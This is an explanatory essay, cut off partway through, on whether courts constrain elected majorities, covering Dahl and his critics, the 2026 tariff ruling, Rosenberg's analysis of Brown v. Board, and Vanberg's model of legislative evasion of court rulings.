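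Graber's examples include *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, which announced a policy that neither the Nixon administration nor the Democrats in Congress had championed. His argument also suggests that in *Dred Scott*, one of Dahl's own examples, the Democrats may have been too divided over slavery in the territories to have a policy for the Court to oppose. Two days before the ruling, the new Democratic president, James Buchanan, said in his inaugural address that the question belonged to the Supreme Court and that he would "cheerfully submit" to its answer.

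Graber accepts Dahl's account of issues that divide the two parties from each other, so his argument limits Dahl's claim more than it contradicts it. It explains how the Court can make major policy without defying anyone strong enough to reverse it. But it is hard to prove that politicians invited a ruling. Graber allows that deference to the courts may amount to "little more than refusing to restrain justices" who already mean to act. Congress might hold back because it welcomes the ruling or because it cannot find the votes to oppose it. A speech like Buchanan's helps to show which reason applies, but politicians usually say nothing.

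### Judges who adjust without being replaced

Epstein, Knight and Martin (2001), in *The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker*, agree with Dahl that unelected judges seldom thwart elected majorities, but mainly for a different reason. Dahl credited new appointments and assumed that justices vote for the policies they sincerely prefer. Epstein and colleagues think justices anticipate how Congress and the president will respond. A justice who expects them to undo a bold ruling may have more lasting influence with a milder one. The Court's rulings should then change when Congress changes, even if no justice leaves. Owen Roberts changed sides before Roosevelt had appointed any justices, as this account would predict, although his motive is unknown.

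On Dahl's account, the Court would side with Congress mainly when the justices share its views. If the justices instead act strategically, they would be most careful when they disagree with Congress, because an unfriendly Congress is more likely to retaliate.

In *Judicial Majoritarianism*, Hall and Ura (2015) tested Dahl's claim on 260 important federal laws enacted from 1949 to 2008. The Court heard 122 challenges to these laws and struck down all or part of the law in 51 of them. For each law, Hall and Ura used the original roll-call votes to estimate how likely the pivotal lawmaker in each year was to support it. The pivotal lawmaker is the one hardest to persuade among those whose agreement is needed to pass the law. If mostly liberal members had voted for a law, for instance, the estimate would be lower for a more conservative Congress.

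The estimated chance that the Court would strike down a law in the year after its enactment was 3.5% when current support in Congress was low and 1.7% when it was high. The difference came from the Court's choice of cases. As support rose from its lowest to its highest level, the chance that the Court would hear a challenge fell from 9% to 3%. Once the Court agreed to hear a case, support had no measurable effect on the outcome.

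This pattern appeared only when the Court was ideologically far from Congress. Whether the justices shared the lawmakers' view of the particular law made no detectable difference. Hall and Ura's findings therefore support Dahl's claim about what the Court does but contradict his explanation for it. Their totals also complicate the claim itself, since 51 rulings against 260 important laws is about one ruling for every five laws.

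The evidence that the justices fear Congress is weaker. Hall and Ura cite an earlier study of 542 petitions, which found no sign that Congress or the president influenced the justices' votes on which cases to hear. Perhaps people don't bring challenges they expect to lose, so many potential cases never reach the justices. Hall and Ura also found no effect from the Court's ideological distance from the president. That is odd if the justices worry that officials won't carry out their rulings, because most of the federal officials who would have to carry them out work for the president.

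### Slower appointments

*The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* (2022) goes further than any of these critics, concluding that Dahl's views are "no longer defensible" and urging political scientists to move beyond his article. It cites research on the liberal consensus of the 1950s, the narrow majorities and declining capacity of more recent Congresses, and the conservative legal movement.

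All of this bears on Dahl's assumptions. A party that may lose the next election can hardly become an alliance that governs for decades. A Congress that struggles to pass laws will also struggle to respond to the Court's rulings, and a movement that screens potential judges carefully can keep its views on the Court long after voters have changed their minds. Even so, Emenaker found in *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides* that Congress later overrode, at least in part, the rulings against 29.3% of the federal acts that the Court struck down under Chief Justice William Rehnquist (1986–2005). Emenaker describes that share as higher than earlier studies had found, but Congress left the rulings against about seven in ten of the acts in place.

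Presidents now appoint justices less often than Dahl found. Between January 1993 and January 2025, they appointed ten in 384 months, or one every 38 months, compared with Dahl's figure of one every 22. The main reason is that justices stay longer. Outside the Beltway's *On the Evolution of SCOTUS* cites the law professor Richard Pildes for an average tenure of about 12 years from 1941 to 1970 and 26 years from 1971 to 2000. With nine seats, a 12-year average produces a vacancy every 16 months and a 26-year average one every 35 months.

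The constant-rate model used earlier for Roosevelt's bad luck shows how much this matters.

| | One appointment every 22 months | One every 38.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of none in a four-year term | 11% | 29% |
| Average number in eight years | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Average time to appoint five justices | 9 years | 16 years |

Presidents appointed no Supreme Court justices in three of the eight terms from 1993 to 2025: Bill Clinton's second, George W. Bush's first and Barack Obama's second. Obama had a vacancy to fill in 2016, but the Senate refused to vote on his nominee. Dahl had expected presidents to get their choices confirmed, but confirmation is much less certain when the other party controls the Senate.

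No party has held the presidency for more than twelve years in a row since 1953. At the recent rate of appointments, a party would usually lose the White House before it had appointed a majority of the Court. The gap between a new majority in the country and a new majority on the Court, which Dahl treated as a brief exception, could become normal.

Luck also matters more when there are fewer appointments. Clinton, Bush and Obama each appointed two justices in eight years, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first four, an outcome that had about a 13% chance at the recent rate. *The Supreme Court Is Overly Insulated* (2024) notes that Republican presidents' nominees have made up a majority of the Court for more than 50 years, although Democrats won six presidential elections in that time. A common reform proposal would limit justices to 18 years of active service and create a vacancy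 every 24 months, close to the rate Dahl assumed.

A justice's party is an imperfect guide to how the justice votes. Several Republican appointees, including Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens, became leading liberals, and Gates convinced Sorauf that party ties were only marginally related to justices' votes. This makes the long Republican majority look less one-sided, but it also weakens Dahl's claim, which depends on presidents getting roughly the judges they wanted.

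Dahl's defenders can turn to the strategic account, which does not require new judges, but the claim can then become too vague to test. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, Pildes made this criticism of the common view that the Court never strays "too far" from the majority. His example was *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that struck down federal limits on corporate campaign spending. Almost any ruling can be made to fit that view unless someone specifies in advance how far is too far.

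### Trump's emergency tariffs

In Trump's second term, six of the nine justices were Republican appointees, including three he had appointed. Dahl would have expected such a Court to support the president, and for the first year it generally did. Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s sweeping ‘Liberation Day’ tariffs* (2026) called the tariff decision a "rare rebuke" after a series of wins. Those wins are hard to interpret because the federal government has historically won most of its cases, and its lawyers choose which lower-court defeats to bring to the justices. The wins also don't show whether the justices agreed with Trump or were avoiding a fight with him.

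The tariffs were a central part of Trump's economic policy. In 2025 he declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and claimed the power to tax imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. According to the American Society of International Law, the rates were up to 25% on goods from Canada and Mexico, up to 145% on some Chinese goods and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorize tariffs.

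Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports, which IEEPA gives the president, from the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives Congress. The Court, which cannot raise money itself, was protecting Congress's power to do so. Its opinion, excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Tariffs*, quotes James Madison's remark that Congress alone has "access to the pockets of the people."

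The votes in the tariff case do not fit Dahl's explanation well. According to TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, and two Trump appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, joined the majority. The six Republican appointees split three to three over a Republican president's signature policy.

The ruling also had a substantial effect. Wiseman (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* that the government had to refund importers. Monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026, and for a time tariffs cost the Treasury money. The bondholder in *Perry*, by contrast, had collected nothing.

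The administration then began replacing the tariffs through other legal routes, and by July 25 it was using several (Kurtzleben, *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat*, 2026). It imposed a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. In June it proposed new tariffs on imports from sixty economies. The Atlantic Council's *Can Section 301 effectively replace IEEPA?* (2026) called this proposal a first step toward rebuilding the tariff wall. In July the administration announced a 25% tariff on some Brazilian goods under Section 301 of the 1974 act.

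This resembles how Congress redrafted its law for harbor workers until the Court accepted it, except that the president already had other statutes to use and needed only months. It supports Dahl's view that a determined government can usually find a lawful way around the Court. It does not directly test his main claim, because no lawmaking majority had voted for the emergency tariffs. Congress could have authorized them with an ordinary law, but Wiseman thought Congress was unlikely even to extend the 10% tariff, with elections approaching and voters unhappy about the cost of living. Dahl never claimed that the Court would lose to a president who, like this one, lacked the votes in Congress.

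The new tariffs were also subject to limits that Trump had avoided by declaring an emergency. A Section 122 tariff expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it, and a Section 301 tariff requires a finding that the targeted country has engaged in unfair trade practices.

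## Rosenberg on Brown v. Board of Education and court-driven change

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that states could not segregate public schools by race. The rulings Dahl counted took effect as soon as judges refused to apply a law, but *Brown* could take effect only if thousands of school boards reassigned students. In much of the South, most white voters opposed this.

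In *The Hollow Hope* (1991, third edition 2023), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg asked whether courts can produce "significant social reform", meaning nationwide change that gives large groups, such as Black Americans or women, rights or goods they had lacked. He used *Brown* as his main test. He concluded that courts can seldom produce such reform unless others with more power are ready to act too.

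### Three constraints on courts

Rosenberg argues that three constraints hold courts back. One is that judges can recognize only rights they can derive from the Constitution and earlier cases. In the 1960s and 1970s, lawyers for the poor wanted the Supreme Court to recognize a constitutional right to public assistance. *Some Legacies of Brown v. Board of Education* (Tushnet, 2004) describes how they won many cases, but only because state rules conflicted with federal welfare statutes. The Court rejected their constitutional claims. When Congress replaced the welfare system in 1996, the earlier victories no longer helped.

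Another constraint is courts' limited independence from politicians, who choose the judges and can change the courts' powers. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to desegregate Detroit's schools by combining them with suburban schools. President Richard Nixon, who opposed busing children to integrate schools, had recently appointed four of the five justices in the majority, as Lassiter (2005) points out in *Does the Supreme Court Matter?* Approving such plans might have led to a constitutional amendment against busing, according to Education Next's *Still Essential* (2024).

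The last constraint is that courts lack the means to carry out their rulings. A judge who finds a school system segregated has no staff to run the schools and no budget to pay for buses. Rosenberg sees this as much of the reason *Brown* failed for a decade.

### When he thinks courts can succeed

Rosenberg thinks courts can overcome these constraints if they have precedents to build on and some political and public support, and if at least one of four other conditions is met. *"The Long Walk Home" to Politics* (Simon, 1992), a review of the book, lists the four conditions: incentives for complying, penalties for resisting, a market that can carry out the ruling, and officials who already want the change and can use the court as cover.

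In 1965 Congress created an incentive to desegregate by offering large grants to school districts that did so. Taking away money a district already received would be a penalty. Some Southern school boards in the 1950s wanted political cover for desegregating. As Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2007) note in *From Brown to Busing*, even a willing board might wait for a court order so that it could justify itself to segregationist voters.

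Rosenberg's example of a market is abortion. After *Roe v. Wade* (1973), doctors and private clinics could offer abortions without waiting for officials to provide them. But in *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, a reply to his critics, Rosenberg notes that American women already had nearly 600,000 legal abortions in 1972. He predicted that overturning *Roe* would at worst reduce the number modestly in the long run. The Court overturned it in 2022, and the national number rose over the next two years, as women in states with bans traveled elsewhere or got pills by mail. That fits his view that demand and willing providers mattered more than the ruling, though a national total doesn't show how much harder it became to get an abortion in those states.

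### The first ten years after Brown

Rosenberg's main test is the share of Black children in the eleven former Confederate states who attended school with any white children. These are his figures for selected years.

| School year | Black children in school with whites |
|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1956–57 | 0.14% |
| 1959–60 | 0.16% |
| 1962–63 | 0.45% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
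| 1965–66 | 6.1% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1970–71 | 85.9% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

Most of the early counts of school desegregation came from the Southern Education Reporting Service, a group of Southern newspaper editors. Its *2 Per Cent In Negro Total Attends Biracial Schools* (1964) reported that 34,105 Black pupils attended biracial schools in 1963–64, out of almost three million in the region.

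The measure is generous because it counts a school as desegregated if it has even one white pupil. TIME's *Desegregation Prospects* reported that about 4,200 Black children in the South attended school with whites in the spring of 1960. Some 3,300 of them lived in west Texas, and another 490 went to a Miami school with eight white pupils. The later figures are generous too. By a stricter measure that Lassiter cites, the share of Southern Black pupils in majority-white schools rose from 19% in 1968 to 45% in 1972. By either measure, though, schools changed very little for ten years and then a great deal over the next ten.

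The ruling had much more effect in the border states, such as Maryland and Missouri, which had also segregated their schools by law. TIME reported that 56.5% of Black pupils in six border states and Washington, D.C., attended school with whites in 1963–64. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that 92.4% of border-state districts had desegregated to some degree, compared with 19.7% of Southern ones. Officials in both regions were subject to the same Constitution and Supreme Court, but many more border-state officials were willing to comply.

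Southern officials resisted mostly by evasion. State legislatures passed a record 96 measures on schools and race in 1956, and Louisiana alone passed 131 over the decade (Leeson (1964), in *Fewer Than One in Ten Negroes Attending Schools with Whites*). Under pupil placement laws, officials assigned each child by criteria that did not mention race, such as ability or a school's capacity, but still kept the schools segregated. Under "freedom of choice" plans, Black families could apply to white schools, but officials could find reasons to reject them, and white neighbors could frighten them out of applying.

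Civil rights lawyers had to challenge segregation one district at a time, and they needed Black parents who were willing to risk their jobs or safety by suing. By 1964 only 7% of Southern districts had court-ordered desegregation plans, according to Cascio and colleagues. Another 19% had desegregated voluntarily, and nearly 75% had no Black children in school with white children. Even a court order usually required little. In its second ruling, *Brown II* (1955), the Supreme Court had told districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed" but set no deadline.

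### Little Rock and Cooper v. Aaron

In September 1957 Arkansas's governor, Orval Faubus, ordered the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock. The school board had a court-approved plan to admit them. A federal judge ordered Faubus to stop interfering, and he withdrew the Guard, but a white mob then gathered at the school. President Dwight Eisenhower, who had stayed neutral on *Brown*, sent about a thousand soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division, and they escorted the students to class.

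The following year the school board asked to postpone desegregation for two and a half years because of the unrest. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court refused. All nine justices signed the opinion, which held that violent opposition did not justify delay and that governors and legislators had to obey the Court's reading of the Constitution. Faubus responded by closing the city's public high schools for the 1958–59 school year.

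Eisenhower's soldiers could overcome open defiance, but they could not make Arkansas run a high school. Closing the schools let the state avoid desegregation without turning Black students away at the door, but it also left white teenagers without a public school. Virginia closed some of its schools too. Lassiter writes that white opinion in the South did not move much toward compliance until politicians had closed schools.

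The Court deserves some credit for that change of opinion. As long as segregation was lawful, white parents did not have to choose between a school with a few Black students and no school. Most of those who had to choose eventually preferred the school, though they only had to accept very few Black students. Little Rock still fits Rosenberg's account well, since it took the army to get nine Black students into one school.

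### Federal money and the threat to withdraw it

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the Justice Department sue segregated school districts, so Black parents no longer had to bring every suit themselves. Title VI of the act also banned racial discrimination in federally funded programs and let agencies cut off the money. The threat was weak until the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 created large grants for districts with many poor children. In their 2007 paper, Cascio and colleagues calculate that the median Southern district could gain grants equal to about 20% of its existing spending by complying.

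The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) decided how much desegregation was enough. In 1965 it required most districts to move only a few Black children into white schools. In 1966 it expected a district with 8 or 9% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools to double that share, and a district with 4 or 5% to triple it. By that fall HEW had delayed or ended payments to more than 20% of districts.

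Rosenberg credits Congress and the executive branch with desegregating the schools, and the timing fits. But the timing cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the Justice Department's new power to sue or of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The same four economists isolated the effect of the money in a later paper, *Paying for Progress* (2009), by using a quirk in the formula for the 1965 grants:

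grant per pupil = (poor children ÷ all pupils) × ½ × the state's average spending per pupil

Suppose one state spent $1,000 per pupil and another spent $2,000. A district where half the children were poor would be due $250 per pupil in the first state and $500 in the second. A district where a tenth were poor would be due $50 in the first and $100 in the second. The poorer district had $200 per pupil more at stake than the richer one in the first state, and $400 more in the second. If money mattered, the poorer district should have desegregated more, relative to the richer one, in the second state than in the first. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected all poor districts alike, or all districts in one state alike.

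The economists applied this method to 916 districts in ten Southern states, excluding those already under court order in 1964. They calculated each grant from pre-program enrollment, because white families who left a desegregating district would otherwise have raised its grant per pupil.

For each additional $100 per pupil in grant money at stake in 1966 (in 2007 dollars), a district was 8.4 percentage points less likely to have under 2% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools. It was 12.9 points more likely to have between 2% and 6%, roughly what HEW required of a typical district. The money had no detectable effect above 6%, so districts seem to have done just enough to get the grants. Grant size did not predict desegregation in 1964, before the program existed, so other differences between the districts are less likely to explain the result.

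The estimates also suggest how much money white school boards were willing to give up to keep segregation. The average district would have needed about $1,200 per pupil to move beyond token desegregation, or 72% of what it spent on each pupil in the early 1960s. The average amount at stake was $277. Cascio and colleagues estimate that the grants account for about 36% of the shift away from token desegregation between 1964 and 1966, which is a lot for one program in its second year, but other causes explain most of the shift. Their method also misses any effect the new laws had on all districts equally, such as the fear of stricter rules.

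The study supports Rosenberg's low opinion of what courts were achieving at the time. In 1966 the median district under a court order had 2.5% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools, while the median for other districts was 5.6%. HEW accepted a court order as proof that a district was complying, so a weak order could protect segregation from the executive branch. The federal appeals court for much of the Deep South complained that districts which "had not moved an inch" were taking refuge in the courts.

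The grants also reduced the need for court orders. Each extra $100 per pupil made a district 6.6 percentage points less likely to be under court order in 1966 and 10 points less likely in 1970. Only 9.6% of the districts were complying through a court order in 1966. The economists estimate that without the grants, courts would have had to supervise nearly 28% of districts to produce the same shift away from token desegregation.

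### The courts after 1968

In 1969, the Nixon administration stopped threatening to withhold money from school districts. The largest increase in desegregation came afterward, as the share of Black children in school with whites rose from 32% in 1968–69 to 86% two years later. Districts that had more money at stake in 1966 were no more desegregated than others by 1968 or afterward.

By then the Supreme Court was demanding much more. In *Green v. County School Board of New Kent County* (1968), it required school boards to produce plans that would work "now", and in *Alexander v. Holmes County* (1969) it ended the "all deliberate speed" standard. In *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg* (1971), it approved busing. Lassiter argues that lawsuits and court rulings, rather than the direct effects of the Civil Rights Act, produced the surge of the early 1970s.

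He gives busing too much credit for desegregation. Cascio and colleagues (2007) found that most of the desegregation between 1956 and 1976 was complete by 1970, before *Swann*. They also found that just under half of Southern districts never came under court supervision in those years, yet all of those districts desegregated to some extent. But some of them may have acted because they expected to lose a lawsuit, and *Green* and *Alexander* came early enough to have contributed to the desegregation before 1970.

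Lassiter also notes that Nixon's White House told officials to hold integration to the minimum the law required. The courts decided what that minimum was. Nixon disliked their decisions and did far less to help the courts than Lyndon Johnson had, but Southern schools desegregated faster under him than under any earlier president.

Earlier action by Congress and HEW helped the judges. The appeals court had adopted HEW's standards in 1966, and the Supreme Court borrowed language for *Green* from HEW's 1968 guidelines. Jack Greenberg, a lawyer for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, later wrote that HEW, "operating at wholesale", had put more Black children in school with whites than "our retail lawsuits".

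The evidence from 1954 to 1964 strongly supports the claim that courts alone achieved little in the South. The claim that courts made no difference is much harder to defend, given what happened in the border states and after 1968. Readers often attribute this second claim to Rosenberg. Strum, for example, writes in *Brown v. Board* that he considers the Court's rulings on social change "irrelevant". Rosenberg objects to such readings and writes, "Of course courts matter!" But he also says that *Brown* "contributed little or nothing to civil rights", which is close to saying that courts made no difference, at least in the case he studied most.

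### Would a firmer order have worked in 1955?

Some critics blame the Court's timidity for the lost decade. The historian David Garrow argued in 1994 that the vague wording of *Brown II* encouraged Southern resistance, and the political scientist Michael McCann wrote of "timid judicial will". The justices were deferential in *Brown II* partly because they feared that an order they could not enforce would damage the Court.

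Rosenberg replies that a different order from the Court would have made no difference, because too few people with power supported desegregation. He points out that clear and strong rulings against segregated transportation and barriers to voting had also changed little. One voting case is a partial exception. Lassiter reports that Black voter registration rose dramatically in large Southern cities after the Court outlawed the Texas Democrats' whites-only primary in 1944, though officials in the Deep South used other means to keep most Black people from voting.

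Simon is more hopeful about what a firmer order could have done. He suggests that it might have provoked violence, which might have drawn in the federal government years earlier, as it did at Little Rock. That is possible, but it would have been dangerous to count on. Eisenhower acted in 1957 only after a governor openly obstructed a federal court, and Congress passed no law threatening schools' funding until 1964.

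Rosenberg is probably right that no wording would have desegregated Mississippi in 1955. But his own theory implies that wording mattered elsewhere, because a vague order is of little use to officials who want to be able to blame a court for the changes they make. The law professor Michael Klarman, who generally doubts the power of courts, writes that *Brown II* gave "inadequate political cover" to those willing to comply. A clear deadline might have helped in parts of Tennessee, North Carolina or Virginia where white leaders cared more about keeping the schools open than about segregation.

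### Did Brown help the civil rights movement?

*Brown* could also have mattered indirectly, by inspiring the protests that led Congress to act. Rosenberg says he meant to write a book defending this idea but could not find the evidence for it.

Rosenberg looked for signs that *Brown* had influenced the press, politicians, white Americans and Black Americans. Magazines covered civil rights slightly more in 1954, but by 1959 coverage had fallen back to its earlier level. Members of Congress rarely mentioned *Brown* in the debates on the civil rights bills of 1957, 1960 and 1964. White opinion on race was already changing gradually, and *Brown* did not noticeably speed up the change. Protest organizers seldom mentioned the ruling when explaining why they had acted. The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, which began in December 1955, grew out of local grievances and followed the example of earlier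 boycotts.

Simon thinks these measures are too crude to support the conclusion. Protests would be expected to get more magazine coverage than a court ruling, which offers no dramatic photographs. Pollsters had questioned few Black Southerners, and a 1955 Gallup poll in which only 53% of them approved of *Brown* may reflect the polling more than their views. What members of Congress said about *Brown* also matters more than how often they mentioned it. Senator Hubert Humphrey, a leading supporter of the 1964 bill, described its purpose as helping with the desegregation "ordered by the Supreme Court".

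Garrow argued that *Brown* directly influenced the Montgomery boycott. On its first night, Martin Luther King Jr. told the crowd, "If we are wrong, the Supreme Court of this nation is wrong." Rosenberg considers such remarks trivial if the movement would have begun and succeeded anyway. King's words show that he expected the ruling to reassure his audience, but they don't show that people would have kept riding the buses without it.

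Tushnet offers a more modest version of Garrow's argument. He says civil rights leaders already knew that segregation was wrong but needed some sign that they could win. *Brown* was the first such sign from the top of a major branch of the national government, and organizers could use it to keep people going when morale fell. This account seems plausible, and such an effect would leave few traces in the records Rosenberg searched. It is also nearly impossible to test. Rosenberg complains that most of his critics have this problem: they assume that *Brown* inspired people, explain that nobody can measure the inspiration, and then conclude that it happened.

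### Klarman's backlash thesis

Klarman agrees with Rosenberg that *Brown* desegregated few Southern schools directly and that economic and political changes would eventually have ended segregation without it. But he argues that the ruling sped up desegregation by enraging white Southerners. Before 1954, Southern politics had been growing slightly more moderate on race. After *Brown*, voters rewarded politicians who promised to resist most fiercely, and those politicians encouraged or tolerated violence against peaceful demonstrators. Television viewers across the country saw police attack marchers in Birmingham in 1963 and in Selma in 1965. Northern opinion turned against the South, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act.

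In 1994 Tushnet objected that this account left too little room for Black Americans' own actions and underrated *Brown* as a statement of constitutional principle. In 2004 he still valued the principle but found Klarman's account of how *Brown* changed race relations "entirely persuasive". Rosenberg, who is not persuaded, accused Klarman of exaggerating *Brown*'s effect to preserve its reputation. He argues that a hostile reaction to a ruling is evidence of impact but not of progress toward what the plaintiffs wanted.

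Rosenberg and Klarman are partly answering different questions. Rosenberg asks whether reformers should go to court, while Klarman asks what *Brown* caused. The chance that opponents will react brutally on television is a poor reason to go to court. But if the backlash against *Brown* led to the Civil Rights Act, the ruling made a large difference, though not in a way its supporters had planned.

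The weakest part of Klarman's argument is the link between *Brown* and the violence. White Southerners had used violence against Black people who challenged segregation long before 1954, and Klarman admits that nobody can know whether the police would have behaved differently without the ruling. He also concedes to Garrow and Tushnet that *Brown* "must have facilitated" protest by making success seem possible.

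### McCann on lawsuits as a way to organize

McCann's objection goes beyond *Brown*. He thinks Rosenberg pays too much attention to what the Supreme Court orders and too little to how ordinary people use the law. In *Rights at Work* (1994), he studied campaigns to raise pay in jobs held mostly by women. He found that lawsuits attracted publicity, helped unions recruit members and pressured employers to negotiate. A count of court victories would miss most of these effects, since judges eventually rejected much of the legal theory behind the lawsuits.

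Rosenberg respects this work but thinks close studies of particular campaigns are hard to generalize from. He also suspects that lawyers talk about building movements mainly after winning cases that changed nothing. His stronger reply is that the NAACP, which spent its scarce money largely on litigation, might have done better to register voters outside the South or press Northern companies to stop discriminating in their Southern operations. He also found that victories can hurt a movement, as when many supporters of legal abortion stopped organizing after *Roe* while its opponents mobilized.

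McCann and Rosenberg could both be right, because the effect of a lawsuit probably depends on what else the movement is doing. The unions in McCann's study were already organizing workers and could use a lawsuit to bargain. A group that spends most of its money on lawsuits may have little left to follow up on a victory.

### A world without Brown

To argue that *Brown* was unnecessary, Rosenberg imagines what would have happened without it. The civil rights movement would have grown anyway, and Congress would have passed the same laws in 1964 and 1965. Some Southern school district would then have faced a state law that required segregation and a federal law that cut its funding if it segregated. The district would have sued, and the Supreme Court would have struck down school segregation in a minor case that few people noticed.

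This story is plausible, but it assumes that Congress would have treated segregated schools as discrimination. Title VI does not define the word. Until 1954 the Court had allowed states to provide "separate but equal" schools, and a Southern district could have argued that it was doing so. *Brown* had ruled out that argument by 1964. Without the ruling, supporters of the bill would have had to add a ban on segregated schools, and Southern senators filibustered even the actual bill for more than two months.

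Rosenberg argues that Title VI owed little to *Brown*, and Congress might have found the votes for an explicit ban. But HEW's threat to withhold money worked on school boards partly because the boards could no longer claim segregation was legal.

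## Vanberg's model of when a legislature obeys a court

A legislature can evade a constitutional ruling much as Southern school boards evaded *Brown*. It can do so even more easily than they could, because it usually writes the replacement law after losing in court. Vanberg (2004) asked when legislators try this, when they don't dare to, and how judges rule when they expect evasion.

### Three rulings and what survived them

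Vanberg's book, *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*, opens with a Bavarian school ordinance that required a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. Followers of the philosopher Rudolf Steiner objected that their children had to "learn beneath the cross." In August 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the requirement as a violation of religious freedom.

Chancellor Helmut Kohl called the decision "incomprehensible", and Bavaria's premier, Edmund Stoiber, vowed that the crucifixes would stay. More than 30,000 people protested in Munich, and a campaign collected over 700,000 signatures. The court tried to calm the public with a press release saying that it had misworded the ruling's first sentence and apparently objected only to crosses the state required.

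That December the Bavarian parliament passed a new rule that still required a cross in every classroom. If parents objected for serious reasons of belief, the principal had to seek a compromise. If that failed, the principal had to find a solution for the individual case that respected the majority's wishes as far as possible. The rule never obliged the principal to take the cross down. One of the court's judges later joked that more crucifixes hung in Bavarian classrooms than before the ruling.

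Vanberg's next case concerns public money for German political parties. Every party that won at least 2% of the vote in a federal election used to receive a fixed "base amount." In 1992 the court struck down the payment because it gave parties a premium on their first votes and so made them less dependent on voters, donors and members. In 1994 the federal parliament, the Bundestag, replaced it with one mark per vote plus an extra 0.30 marks for each of the first 5 million votes.

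Any party with more than 5 million votes therefore still collected a fixed premium, now 1.5 million marks. A smaller party's premium depended on how many votes it won, so the new law moved some way toward what the court wanted, but it still paid extra for the first votes. Fifteen Social Democrats refused to vote for it on constitutional grounds, and President Richard von Weizsäcker signed it only after a long delay.

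The third case is American. Congress often let a federal agency make decisions but kept the right to cancel them by a vote of one house, known as a legislative veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the law only by passing a statute, which requires the approval of both houses and gives the president a chance to veto it. Congress removed legislative vetoes from some statutes, but between 1983 and 1992 it passed more than 200 new statutes that contained one, usually requiring an agency to get a congressional committee's approval. Vanberg takes this count from the scholar Louis Fisher, who concluded that agreements between Congress and the executive branch mattered more here than the Court's doctrine.

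The evasions succeeded for different reasons. Bavarians knew that the crosses were still up, and many were glad. Hardly any American voters would have heard about a committee's right to approve an agency's decisions. In Germany, the established parties all profit from subsidies, so the opposition, which would normally want to expose a government's evasion, had little to gain from it.

Observers disagree about how common such evasion is. Vanberg cites a 1998 article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, which concluded that legislative majorities in Germany routinely get around rulings that are politically damaging or expensive. Schroeder (2022), in *Pushing Boundaries*, calls evasion in Germany uncommon overall, though frequent enough to worry the court. Courts elsewhere have had more trouble. The first president of Italy's constitutional court resigned in protest because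 the government kept failing to enforce the court's decisions.

In Russia, regional governments routinely ignored the Constitutional Court until President Vladimir Putin pushed through a law in 2001 that set deadlines for compliance. The law penalized regional governments but not the federal government. This fits Dahl's view that courts are most effective against local officials whom the national government also wants to control.

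### When does it pay to evade?

Vanberg's chapter *Transparency and Judicial Deference* argues that legislators obey rulings they dislike largely because they fear a public backlash. The risk of a backlash depends on how much people support the court and on how likely they are to notice an evasion, which Vanberg calls transparency. *Court of Public Opinion* (Stephenson 2004) suggests that voters might back the judges because they can learn more about a law from a court's objection than from the government's praise.

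Vanberg's account concentrates on the public, but legislators can have other reasons to obey. Another chapter, *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency*, mentions the theory that parties that alternate in power value independent judges, presumably because each expects to need them when in opposition.

Vanberg treats the conflict as a game between a governing majority and a court, with the public watching more or less closely. The majority moves first and decides whether to pass a law, without being sure how the court would rule on it. If someone challenges the law, the court upholds it or strikes it down, without being sure how the majority would respond to a defeat. If the court strikes the law down, the majority either complies with the ruling or evades it.

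The easiest way to analyze such a game is to start with the last move. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from Vanberg. Suppose the policy is worth 10 to the majority and exposed evasion costs it 30 in lost support. Complying is worth 0, because the majority gives up the policy. Evading is worth

10 − 30 × (chance of exposure)

At a 20% chance of exposure, evasion is worth 4, and the majority evades. At 50% it is worth −5, and the majority complies. The two choices are equally good at one third, so the majority obeys only above that chance. In general, the threshold is the value of the policy divided by the penalty for exposed evasion.

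Public support for the court determines how much the legislature loses if its disobedience is exposed. With the policy still worth 10, the threshold changes with support as follows.

| Cost of exposed evasion | Chance of exposure above which the majority obeys |
|---|---|
| 60 | 17% |
| 30 | 33% |
| 12 | 83% |
| 8 | none: it evades even if exposure is certain |

A very popular court can therefore manage with a fairly inattentive public, but its popularity doesn't help if nobody can tell that the majority has evaded its ruling. Public attention doesn't help a court that is unpopular. The committee vetoes that Congress kept after *Chadha* are an example of evasion with almost no chance of exposure. With the Bavarian crosses, exposure was certain but did almost no political harm, and Stoiber may even have gained votes from it.

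### Judges who defer and legislators who hold back

The court moves before the majority decides whether to obey, so it has to guess. Suppose that an obeyed ruling is worth 4 to the judges, an ignored one costs them 6 in lost authority, and upholding the law is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of obedience, striking down the law is worth

4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6

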